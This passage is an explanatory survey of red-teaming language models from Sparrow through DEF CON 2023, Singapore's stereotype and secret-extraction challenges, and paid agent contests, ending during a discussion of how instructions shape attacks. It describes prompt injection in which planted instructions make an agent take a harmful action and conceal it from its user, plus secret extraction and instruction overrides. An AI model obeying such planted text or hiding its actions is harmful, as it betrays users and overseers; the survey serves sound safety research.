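In September 2022, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described Sparrow, a chatbot with 70 billion parameters that could search the web (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). The researchers took the opposite approach to red-teaming from Anthropic's. They wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and showed each red-teamer one of them. The red-teamer tried to make Sparrow break that rule, then said whether it had.

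The researchers used these judgments to train a model to estimate the chance that a conversation broke a given rule. As at Anthropic, they used the model both to choose among several replies (eight in Sparrow's case) and to train the chatbot through RLHF. The final version of Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of the attacks. Attackers reported success 35% of the time across all types of Anthropic's models, but the difference doesn't show that Sparrow was safer, because Anthropic's attackers could aim at any harm and many of them faced models with little or no protection.

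Glaese and colleagues compared the two approaches directly, using an earlier chatbot without the new training. In 538 conversations, red-teamers tried to make the chatbot break one specific rule. In another 540, they tried to make it say anything harmful, with the specific rules listed as examples. Other people then checked all the conversations against the rules.

Red-teamers were better at breaking a rule when it was their target. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which people rarely thought of trying even though it was on their list. This suggests that Anthropic could have got attacks on coding by assigning some workers to it, and that just mentioning coding in the instructions might not have been enough.

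Specific rules also made it easier for raters to agree. On a scale similar to kappa, their agreement was 0.53 on whether a conversation had broken any of the specific harm rules and 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general. Given a conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, the rule-based classifier gave the first a higher score 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier trained on the same conversations with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

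But rules can only cover harms their writers thought of. At least 19 of the conversations with the general instruction, about 3%, revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered, involving misinformation or dangerous information. A developer could use open-ended attacks to discover new problems and targeted ones to measure and repair known ones. Ganguli and colleagues had reached much the same view about combining open exploration with a list of known harms.

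Sparrow remained weak on five rules, covering stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice, and legal advice. DeepMind had collected less data on these because it limited how much upsetting material red-teamers had to deal with. The web searches sometimes made things worse by finding pages that supported a stereotype or a piece of medical advice.

Some harms show up only across many conversations. Sparrow could obey the rule against stereotypes every time and still hardly ever mention women when people asked about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues therefore tested for bias across many questions, using a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means always favouring the stereotype. One test asks who a pronoun refers to in sentences about people's jobs. On that test, the training that had made Sparrow better at following its rules raised its bias from 0.06 to 0.10.

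## 2023 to 2026: Invited experts, public events and paid competitions

In 2022, Anthropic couldn't be sure that its crowdworkers knew enough to judge answers about subjects such as chemistry. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that this problem gets worse as models reason better about specialised subjects, because people need to know more to judge how risky the answers are.

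Developers therefore invited specialists. They also provided their models for public events, where participants were less expert but much more varied, and later sponsored competitions with cash prizes.

### OpenAI's outside experts

OpenAI had used outside red-teamers since testing its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it asked more than 50 experts to test the model. Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act on its own or seek power. But Gillespie and colleagues note that the experts came mainly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. They also object that companies tend to reward such experts with prestige, free use of the models or job prospects instead of money.

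Later in 2023, OpenAI began recruiting a standing network of outside experts so that it wouldn't have to assemble a new group for every release.

The version of the model that experts get strongly affects what they can find. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but its behaviour may change completely before release. A nearly finished version shows which weaknesses remain despite the safeguards, but it may lack the monitoring that will protect the released product. Only the released product has all its protections, and by then the public is using it too.

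OpenAI has given testers access through the ordinary product, through an API that lets them send messages from their own programs, and through pages that show several answers side by side. Some testers get open-ended instructions to explore, while others get a set subject and a description of the attacker to imitate. Testers submit the conversation, the type of problem, a severity rating and their reasons for the rating.

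Ahmad and colleagues don't say how long the testers had. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published exercises and methods and found that the time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

### From one failure to a repeatable test

Expert testing is expensive, so OpenAI tries to reuse the results. Its staff first decide whether an existing policy covers what the red-teamer found. If none does, they may write a new policy or change how they want the model to behave. They can then turn the red-teamer's messages into an automated test and run it on every later version.

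DALL-E 3 is an image generator that takes its instructions from a language model. Red-teamers found gaps in how it handled misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, and OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more requests like theirs. A classifier based on GPT-4 then checked whether the language model refused each forbidden request, or rewrote it acceptably, before DALL-E 3 drew anything.

Sometimes the red-teamers find a failure that nobody had thought to test for. While talking to GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, they found that it occasionally imitated the user's voice when it answered. OpenAI built safeguards against this and a test that detects when the model departs from its assigned voice.

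These tests are easy to repeat, but even a thousand variations on an expert's request cover mostly what that expert thought of. In the DALL-E 3 test, GPT-4 both wrote the variations and graded the outcomes, so if it failed to recognise a type of request as harmful, it could have missed the problem at both stages.

### Two thousand people in Las Vegas

DEF CON is a large annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, and AI Village is a group that runs machine learning security events there. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap* describes the year the group spent organising a public red-teaming event. Producing hate speech on site would have broken the conference's code of conduct, so the organisers sent DEF CON Anthropic's 2022 paper to show that the exercise was serious.

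The companies were harder to persuade. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, thousands of people posted its failures online without warning OpenAI first, and a request from a group of hackers seemed likely to lead to more of this. By the end of January 2023 the organisers had decided to cancel. A non-profit called SeedAI revived the plan with a trial for 30 community college students, and the White House's science office gave its support. The companies then agreed to take part if the organisers hid which model was which and waited six months before disclosing what people had found.

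The event ran for two and a half days in August 2023. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. About 2,500 people were queuing before the doors opened, and 2,244 took part, including 220 students whom SeedAI had flown in from 18 states. According to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, the participants included security researchers with decades of experience and an 11-year-old who got directions to a nonexistent volcano from a chatbot.

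Each person had 50 minutes at a laptop and could choose among 21 challenges. Players submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had succeeded. New England Public Media (2023) reported that getting a model to make a false claim about a historical figure was worth 20 points and getting it to show bias was worth 50. The three people with the most points each won a graphics processor worth $4,500.

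The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the number of conversations for each challenge. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives success rates for eight of the challenges, taken from the organisers' final report.

| Challenge: get the model to… | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Do a sum wrongly | 1,668 | 76% |
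| Describe an invented place as real | 1,069 | 61% |
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | more than half |
| Give the player control of a fictional company's network | 1,378 | more than half |
| Invent or misstate a law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

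### What the DEF CON figures mean

The 76% for sums is the share of submissions that graders accepted. It isn't the chatbots' error rate, because players submitted a conversation only when they thought they had won. Over the whole event, graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%. The organisers' slides list 45.39%, which doesn't match their own totals. Players held 17,469 conversations, and only about 15% led to an accepted submission.

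Neither percentage measures how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. Players could abandon a conversation at any point, and some ran out of time. They also chose which challenges to attempt. Six of the 21 challenges attracted half of the conversations, and the challenge about a hidden credit card number alone attracted 13%.

The low rates are ambiguous too. Graders might have rejected a submission because the model behaved well, or because they had a stricter definition of failure than the player. CyberScoop describes a player who got a model to say that doctors were more valuable than people in other professions. Some judges thought this was a harmless remark about the profession's usefulness to society. Rumman Chowdhury, whose non-profit Humane Intelligence helped to organise the event, thought it did rank people, because who gets to be a doctor isn't random.

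The organisers had anticipated this problem. At a second trial, held at Howard University in July, one of them couldn't grade several submissions because he lacked the cultural background, and they concluded that final grading needed more than one person.

The event also could not show whose chatbot was safest. CyberScoop reported that the organisers' agreements with the companies would probably rule out a comparison, and the models were too different for a fair one anyway. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the final report's warning that some companies had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection. The published rates are therefore averages over products that are not interchangeable.

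The event was much better at finding flaws. ITPro Today reports that one well-known trick for overriding a chatbot's instructions failed all 580 times people tried it, while a question with a mistake in it often worked. When someone asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, the chatbot praised the country's iron reserves. The final report concludes that people can mislead a chatbot this way by accident, since they tell it what they believe when they ask for help. Someone with a mistaken idea about tax law could easily come away more confident in it.

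Some discoveries also depended on who took part. Carlos Moreno, who leads an arts non-profit in Tulsa, asked a chatbot about an early Oklahoma politician and got a flowery answer about the politician's support for Native Americans that left out his part in passing racist laws. An engineer in California would probably not have noticed the omission. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told CyberScoop that even with a large evaluation team, a company can't get this breadth internally.

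AI Village changed the format the next year. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 people at DEF CON 2024 tested a single named model, OLMo, against its published documentation. They wrote 200 reports of behaviour outside the model's documented purpose, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. Graders could judge the reports against a written standard, and the findings were about a particular model, but there were far fewer of them than the year before.

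### Singapore's test of stereotypes

Only 414 of the conversations at DEF CON 2023 were for the challenge on languages other than English. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence ran an exercise that focused almost entirely on such languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, looked for cultural stereotypes in four language models.

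The experts first met online to list the stereotypes that mattered in their own countries, many of which a standard American test of bias would not have covered. The Indian participants added caste to the organisers' categories, and the South Koreans added physical appearance. The Vietnamese pointed out that age bias in their country works against the young.

Each country's team tested three of the models, under code names, in English and in a regional language. They were told to avoid hacking tricks and write as ordinary users would, for instance by asking for advice about a colleague instead of demanding an insulting story. The messages resembled those in Microsoft's user studies of Tay, except that the testers were hoping for a bad answer.

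Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 answers the experts flagged, or 60%. In December, 308 people took part in an online version, and annotators accepted 1,887 of 3,104 flagged answers, or 61%.

IMDA reports that 86% of the successes in the first exercise took a single message, but the scoring encouraged this. The organisers wanted single questions for a future benchmark, so they gave three points for a success that took one message and only one point for a success that took three, the most messages the rules encouraged.

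Regional languages accounted for 69% of the successes, and IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards work less well outside English. That may be right, but IMDA acknowledges that the experts' language skills affected the split. People who write more fluently in Thai than in English will make more attempts in Thai, and so find more failures there even if the model is equally safe in both. A success rate for each language would have been better evidence.

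IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) summarises a second challenge, in which more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract secrets from simulated apps. Each app held a hidden piece of text, and players succeeded by obtaining it, so nobody had to argue about what counted as harm. One participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to get the secret out of an app in English, but only a single question in Khmer. That comparison comes from only one person and one app.

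### Competitions for money

By 2025, companies were selling AI agents, which are language models that can also take actions such as sending email, changing files or buying things. A user can attack an agent directly. An attacker can also plant hostile instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, which is called indirect prompt injection. The user may never see these instructions.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, runs public contests to look for these weaknesses. Its largest in 2025 lasted from 8 March to 6 April. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was the main sponsor, and several leading developers contributed. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to produce 44 target behaviours in agents built on 22 models, all in simulated settings. Software judged the attempts within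 moments, and contestants could appeal its decisions to human experts at the Institute.

About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Gray Swan (2025) reports rates for individual models from 1.5% for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 6.5% for Meta's Llama 3.3. Yet contestants broke every model and elicited every target behaviour many times, which matters more than the low success rate of a typical attempt to someone who plans to keep attacking a bank's agent until an attempt succeeds.

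Prizes totalling $171,800 went to 161 people. Contestants earned them for the number of different model-and-behaviour combinations they broke, for speed, for being the first to break a combination, and, if they were newcomers, for their first success. The top ten won about $53,700, nearly a third of the money. The other 151 winners averaged about $780, and about 1,800 people received no money. The top five all finished on 924 breaks, presumably the maximum, so speed decided their order.

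These rules discourage the templates that filled Anthropic's dataset, because breaking the same combination twice doesn't add to the total. The comparison between models still isn't entirely fair. OpenAI's o3, for example, joined near the end, when contestants had already practiced on the other models for weeks, which may have raised the success rate of attacks on it.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller follow-up with a $40,000 prize fund. The 464 participants tried to plant instructions that would make an agent do something harmful and then give its user a normal-looking answer. A program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model scored whether the answer hid it.

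An action is easier to judge than a remark, because it's possible to check whether an agent deleted a file, for example. But in 34 of the 41 scenarios the judgement also depended on the language model's score, which had to exceed 7 out of 10, and the organisers hadn't tuned that threshold on the contest's data.

Contestants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions, and the choice between them affects any comparison with the DEF CON figures. Dziemian and colleagues report the rate per attempt. They first removed exact duplicates, though an attack with a single changed word would still have counted as new.

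By this measure, the 13 models ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to one-off attacks, because contestants could see the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. That claim seems too strong, because the rate averages over beginners and experts. The paper notes that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence, and an agent that faced only those people would do worse.

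Most of the successful attacks remain private. Each developer received the attacks on its own models, and the British and American governments' AI institutes received everything. The 95 published attacks were on Qwen, an open Chinese model, and none of them had worked on the closed models. The organisers have more reason for secrecy with agents that handle money than Anthropic had with its chatbots in 2022.

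These contests have since become routine. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, recommends them because fixed tests don't adapt as attackers do. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the AI company Reflection published in November, lists further rounds of the follow-up contest in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents in the form customers use.

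### Red-teaming in law

Governments took up red-teaming at about the same time as DEF CON. In the summer of 2023 the White House got voluntary promises from leading AI companies to test their models adversarially. President Biden's executive order of 30 October then required developers to give the government the results of all red-team safety tests on models that posed a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order also directed NIST, the US standards agency, to develop rigorous standards for such tests, as Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) explains.

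The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, and with it went the duty to report results.

The European Union's AI Act has been more durable. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those it classifies as posing a "systemic risk", to carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act sets no minimum number of testers or hours, so a company could in principle comply with a large team of chemists and hackers or with a much smaller effort, and only its documentation would show the difference.

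### The charge of "security theater"

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk of AI verges on security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. They allowed that companies might be doing effective work in private. But they objected that the public descriptions were so loose that almost any activity could qualify, so outsiders learned very little from an announcement that experts had red-teamed a model.

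The incentives make this worry reasonable. Gillespie and colleagues point out that red-teaming reassures customers, investors and regulators, and that OpenAI featured it prominently when it announced its video generator Sora. A company that hires red-teamers chooses which version of the model they see, decides whether their findings break its policies, and controls what it publishes, so its press releases can describe a token exercise in the same words as an honest one.

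Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI cite Feffer's paper and agree that red-teaming on its own is "not a panacea". They add that a model can change after testing, that smaller companies may not be able to afford red-teaming, and that it needs outside standards for what happens when testers find a risk.

In reply, they point out that red-teamers found a way around DALL-E 2's defences against sexual images, which OpenAI then strengthened before release, and that red-teamers also caught GPT-4o imitating its users. Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts bring knowledge a company lacks and reduce conflicts of interest. However, OpenAI still selects those experts.

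The products in these examples changed, which is evidence against the claim that red-teaming is only a performance. The complaint about disclosure still stands, because companies choose which successes to describe and an outsider can't tell how many findings led to no change. Two years later, Feffer and colleagues were still finding reports that mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions.

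Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* asks for a fuller public account of how OpenAI acts on what its red-teamers find. A company could publish much of this without revealing any attacks. It could state how many people tested a model and for how long, how many serious problems they reported, and how many of those it had fixed by release.

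## 2023 to 2026: Who should be on the team, and what they should be told

Microsoft and OpenAI have published advice, based mostly on their own experience, on how to choose red-teamers and how to instruct them. Researchers have since tested parts of this advice, with mixed results.

### Whom to recruit

In its guide *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, Microsoft tells companies that build products on language models to choose red teamers whose experience, demographics and expertise suit the product. A team testing a chatbot for healthcare providers needs medical experts, for instance.

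Microsoft also recommends recruiting people with different mindsets. Security testers think like attackers, while ordinary users who had no part in building the product are better at finding harms a regular customer might run into. Microsoft tested its Bing chatbot this way, looking both for ways to subvert it and for harmful answers to well-meaning users.

The guide suggests assigning experts to the harms they know about. Once the product has a working interface, a company can also assign people to particular features so that none goes untested. Microsoft suggests considering whether to swap assignments between rounds to bring in fresh perspectives, though people then need time to learn their new assignments.

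Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI say a team might vary in professional background, education, gender, age, location and languages. The best mix depends on the model. For DALL-E 3, unlike for GPT-4, OpenAI mainly wanted testers with experience of misleading images and biased depictions of people. Ahmad and colleagues suggest starting by asking, for each area of testing, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" OpenAI's staff usually choose the first areas to test because they have seen the early test results, and outside testers then add risks that the staff hadn't considered.

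Large companies can follow much of this advice. Microsoft says the members of its AI red team speak 17 languages between them, including Flemish, Mongolian and Telugu. Experience is harder to find. *Organization Matters* (2025) describes interviews with 15 people who worked on or studied red-teaming. More than half had been doing it for under a year, and the most experienced had four years.

### A six-person team

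Suppose an electricity company has a customer-service chatbot that explains bills, arranges payment plans and updates account details. It can afford six red-teamers.

| Red-teamer | What they would catch | Why the others would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Security tester | The chatbot reveals another customer's address | They wouldn't think of impersonating a customer |
| Former call-centre worker | It quotes the wrong fee for moving house mid-contract | The fee sounds plausible |
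| Debt adviser | It offers a payment plan that leaves out the customer's protection against disconnection | The reply is polite and seems helpful |
| Customer with no link to the company | It agrees with a mistaken idea about how the meter works | The specialists know too much to make the mistake |
| Bengali speaker | It leaves out a safety warning when it answers in Bengali | They can't read the answer |
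| Customer who relies on a ventilator at home | It treats a question about a planned power cut as routine | They don't know what a power cut means for that household |

Only the security tester is looking for a way to defeat the chatbot. The other five mostly ask reasonable questions and know enough to recognize a wrong answer. In a second round, the company might ask the debt adviser to test account changes. She may know that abusive people sometimes try to get into a former partner's account, which a security tester could easily overlook.

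A team of six still leaves many gaps. One Bengali speaker can't represent every customer who speaks Bengali, let alone those who speak Polish. The company has to decide which failures would matter most and recruit people likely to find them.

### Does the tester's background matter?

*STAR*, a Google DeepMind study (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), provides some evidence for including ordinary users. It combined thousands of conversations from its own red-teaming, Anthropic's 2022 dataset and DEF CON 2023 with conversations that real users of a chatbot had flagged as bad. Software sorted them into 20 groups by topic. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into a group about advice and recommendations, compared with fewer than 1% of the red-team conversations. Many of these flagged conversations weren't safety failures, since users may flag an answer merely because it is useless,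 but the red-teamers had hardly looked at the area where users complained most.

The study was mainly meant to test whether a person's identity affects red-teaming. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a company's chatbot. For each conversation, they received one rule to make the chatbot break. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, they also received a target group defined by race, gender or both. Members of the target group carried out about half of these attacks, and outsiders the rest. Two people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't". If their ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person weighed their reasons.

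Belonging to the target group didn't make people better attackers. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of their attacks and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Belonging to the target group made a difference to the ratings. Members of the group thought the chatbot had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of the conversations they rated, compared with about 40% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, which isn't a significant difference. Weidinger and colleagues also combine the two rules, but that result is less reliable. They give the outsiders' combined rate as 30% in the text and as 38% or 39% in their tables, although it should lie between the outsiders' rates for the two rules, which are both about 41%.

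The two sets of raters also objected to different things. Members of the group were more likely to object to indirect references and to flattering stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot did not challenge a user's offensive remark, and more willing to excuse an answer because it included a disclaimer. A team made up only of members or only of outsiders would therefore have missed some problems.

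These results have limits. Only 17% of the conversations had raters of both kinds, so the two groups mostly judged different conversations. Matched raters were also told in their instructions that their lived experience made them the best judges, which may have encouraged them to find something wrong. All the participants lived in the United States.

Still, the study gives a company a stronger reason to include affected people among its judges than to expect their attacks to succeed more often. They could find different failures, which a success rate would not show because it counts a familiar slur and a subtle new insult equally.

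### Red-teaming a stereotype about oneself

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what insiders do. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Koreans call these universities by the derogatory word *jibangdae* and often assume that their students and graduates are less able. The prejudice affects hiring, dating and marriage. It is easy to defend as a fair judgment of merit, so outsiders may not see it as prejudice.

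The researchers advertised on two Korean online forums, and 117 people responded. They excluded seven whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested the task might harm them. Participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours. After a 20-minute introduction to AI bias and red-teaming, they spent up to 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, produce harmful stereotypes about people like them. The session ended with a breathing exercise, an interview and a debriefing.

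The participants made 82 attacks. They judged 52 of them successful (63%), 16 failed and 14 ambiguous. Many struggled at first but improved quickly after their first success. They set their attacks in situations they had faced or dreaded, such as job interviews, blind dates and meals with relatives. One participant, a private tutor, used what older students had told him about parents who wanted tutors only from prestigious universities.

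Kim and colleagues went through the chatbots' answers with the participants' notes and counted 139 instances of harmful behaviour and 41 of safe behaviour. The most common harmful behaviour, with 35 instances, was assuming that regional universities were inferior. In another 27, the chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Participants were especially critical of answers that advised people to overcome discrimination through their own efforts, which an outsider might well have read as encouragement.

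Several participants believed that only an insider could have done this work. One said that someone who hadn't experienced the stereotype "can't ask deeper questions". They may be right, but the study had no outsiders to compare them with. Participants also often condemned a chatbot for failing to challenge a prejudiced remark, which Weidinger and colleagues had found to be more typical of outsiders. A proper test would give insiders and outsiders the same chatbot and the same amount of time, then have judges count the different kinds of failure without knowing who wrote each attack. Kim and colleagues call for this kind of comparison.

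### What it cost them and what they gained

Participants answered psychological questionnaires before and after the attacks. In the table, the effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. Researchers usually consider a value of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Change | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
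| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of being stigmatised | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | – | 0.24 |
| Positive emotions | No clear change | – | 0.71 |

The increases in distress and negative emotions are convincing. The fall in esteem for the group is much less certain, because one of six tests can easily reach a p-value of 0.049 by chance. The study also had no control group, so it can't show how much of the distress came from the attacks being about the participants themselves. Reading insults about somebody else for 45 minutes might have upset them too.

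Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Several participants took the chatbot's answers as the views of Korean society, since it had learned from so many people's writing. One thought that other people secretly held the same opinions and that the chatbot was now saying them aloud.

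Participants found it painful to get a chatbot to insult them, but it also gave them a sense of achievement. A refusal could be comforting, because the chatbot seemed to be on their side. But the one participant whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to get a machine to call him inferior.

Most participants nevertheless spoke well of the experience and said they would do it again. Fourteen wanted more time. They had learned how easily a chatbot could be prompted to give prejudiced answers, and many felt they were protecting other people who came from regional universities. Some planned to be more careful with AI in future. The researchers recorded only immediate impressions and didn't follow up, and people who volunteer for such a study are probably more willing than most to talk about a painful subject.

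Participants could stop at any time on full pay, and researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress. Nobody reported lasting distress afterwards. The safeguards may have helped, but Kim and colleagues didn't compare them, so they can't say which ones mattered. They suggest also rewarding red-teamers for recording good answers, so that a chatbot's decent behaviour doesn't count as the tester's failure.

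### When inclusion becomes extraction

Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to describe their marginalisation can easily become exploitative. The company gets expertise it lacks, while the red-teamer relives humiliation for a small fee or for nothing. Inside a company, the burden may fall on the few minority employees, who may not be able to refuse. Companies increasingly outsource red-teaming to contractors, often overseas, whose workers have less protection.

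The objection applies even when nobody gets hurt. Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, imagine Thuy, a Vietnamese activist whom a technology company pays once to label photographs of cultural objects for its image generator. Her work improves the generator, and the company then charges her neighbours to use it. Textbook publishers can make accurate pictures of Vietnamese life without hiring anyone Vietnamese, and swindlers can make more convincing fakes.

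The case is invented and concerns labelling, but a red-teamer who exposes a stereotype likewise hands over knowledge once and has no say in what the company does with it. Dalal and colleagues want companies to be honest about who will benefit, and communities to have some ownership and control of what they help to build. They don't conclude that companies should leave these communities out.

Kim and colleagues reply that participants can gain something too, and that a company should treat them as experts by experience and pay them accordingly. Their own participants show that people can find the work worthwhile, but this answers only part of the objection, because people can feel empowered and still get a bad deal. The participants hoped their attacks would make AI fairer, yet nothing in the study obliged the chatbots' developers to fix the problems participants found. Participants also earned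 only $38 a session, or about $15 to $19 an hour, for work that the researchers knew would be distressing.

Leaving people out also does harm. Gillespie and colleagues point out that social media platforms that relied on their own employees often underestimated the harms women and minorities faced. They then encountered those harms as users, without pay or counselling.

So the objection is best understood as one about the terms of the work. A company can let people stop without losing pay, and can tell them afterwards which of their findings it fixed. It can also offer them the job of judging attacks that other people have written, so that they still have to read insults but don't have to invent them. Judging is also where Weidinger and colleagues found that identity made a difference.

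### Can a model play the missing people?

A cheaper option is to have a language model imitate people who aren't on the team. For *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) built a system that rewrites harmful requests from the point of view of an invented person, or persona. They based it on RainbowPlus, an existing automated red-teaming program that varies the type of risk and the style of attack. Some personas were experts, such as a political strategist, and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. The researchers wrote four personas and had a model generate others to suit each request. They tested the personas on six target models.

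| Version | Attack success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas made the attacks more successful. The two fixed ordinary-user personas did slightly worse than no persona, which isn't surprising because the system starts from requests that are already harmful. A yoga instructor's version of such a request is still harmful, and most real yoga instructors would never make it. The test therefore shows little about failures in everyday use, and finding those failures is the main reason for recruiting ordinary users.

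Another limitation is that the diversity score measures only how few words the attacks have in common, so a model can raise it by mentioning yoga in one attack and firearms in the next. A higher score may have little to do with how people who have lived different lives see the answer.

A model also judged whether each attack had succeeded. This is a serious gap, because Weidinger and colleagues found a difference between insiders and outsiders in their ratings. Microsoft considers language models able to recognise hate speech, though less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. But people disagree about what counts as hate speech, partly depending on whom it targets, and a single automatic judge can reflect only one of their views.

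Deng and colleagues don't claim that personas can replace people, and they say the generated personas are sometimes fairly stereotypical. They also gave the tool to 11 people who tested AI systems for a living. One of them noticed that most of the rewritten attacks sounded like they were written by an outsider describing a group, not by a member of it.

The tool did help these testers think of new attacks. All of them were surprised by what it produced from personas they had written, and several used its suggestions when they were stuck. The testers who edited the attacks most had the most success, while those who wrote the most personas had the least. With only 11 people, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that much of the success came from human editing.

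Personas may also make the job easier to bear. Ten of the 11 wrote at least one persona based on themselves, and testers were more reluctant to push such a persona towards harmful content. One said that writing "I" felt too close. An invented character gave them some distance, though it was probably less realistic.

Personas help a small team come up with more ideas. The electricity company could generate a hundred imaginary customers in an afternoon, and one of them might be on a ventilator. But the company would still need somebody who knows the right answer to give that customer. Deng and colleagues recommend that people from the community review the personas, or ideally help write them, when the stakes are high.

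### What to tell the team

Microsoft advises companies to begin with open-ended testing, in which red-teamers explore and record anything that seems wrong. The companies then use the results to write a list of harms, with definitions and examples, for red-teamers in later rounds. Each round's instructions should cover its purpose, what to test and for how long, how to record findings, and who to ask for help. Microsoft also suggests a shared spreadsheet, so that people can borrow ideas and avoid repeating each other's attacks. This is a sensible way to find new problems, but it could also lead a diverse team to try the same few tricks.

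Instructions strongly affect what red-teamers look for. Weidinger and colleagues gave their red-teamers up to five requirements at a time, including a rule, a target group and how aggressive to be. About 42% of the sampled conversations fell into two of the 20 topic groups, both about gender or race, as the researchers had intended. Conversations also clustered under the looser instructions at Anthropic and DEF CON, but around topics such as crime and passwords. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions don't give broader coverage, but the three exercises used different people and chatbots, so the comparison isn't controlled. DeepMind's earlier work on Sparrow found that open-ended attacks occasionally exposed harms that no rule covered. Weidinger and colleagues also acknowledge that detailed requirements may hamper experts.

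In November 2026, Feffer and colleagues studied instructions more systematically. Of the 228 exercises and methods in their review, 38 were manual and 190 automated. They found thirteen ways in which the instructions and the arrangements around them varied:

- how specific the risk is, how long the instructions are, and whether they include examples or definitions of harm
- the expertise of the participants, their role, the system they attack, and what they are allowed to do
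- how success is judged, how findings must be reported, time and other limits, whether people work simultaneously, and what they get for it

The researchers then tested the first four properties in a simulation. They took the instructions from five real exercises with human red-teamers, including Anthropic's in 2022 and the Korean study, and had a language model rewrite them to target harm to people's autonomy, bodies or minds. Each kind of harm had three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the levels went from physical harm in general to loss of life to information about making a particular poison. A model wrote 100 attacks for each set and sent them to five target models, making 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results.

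| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk described broadly / in some detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
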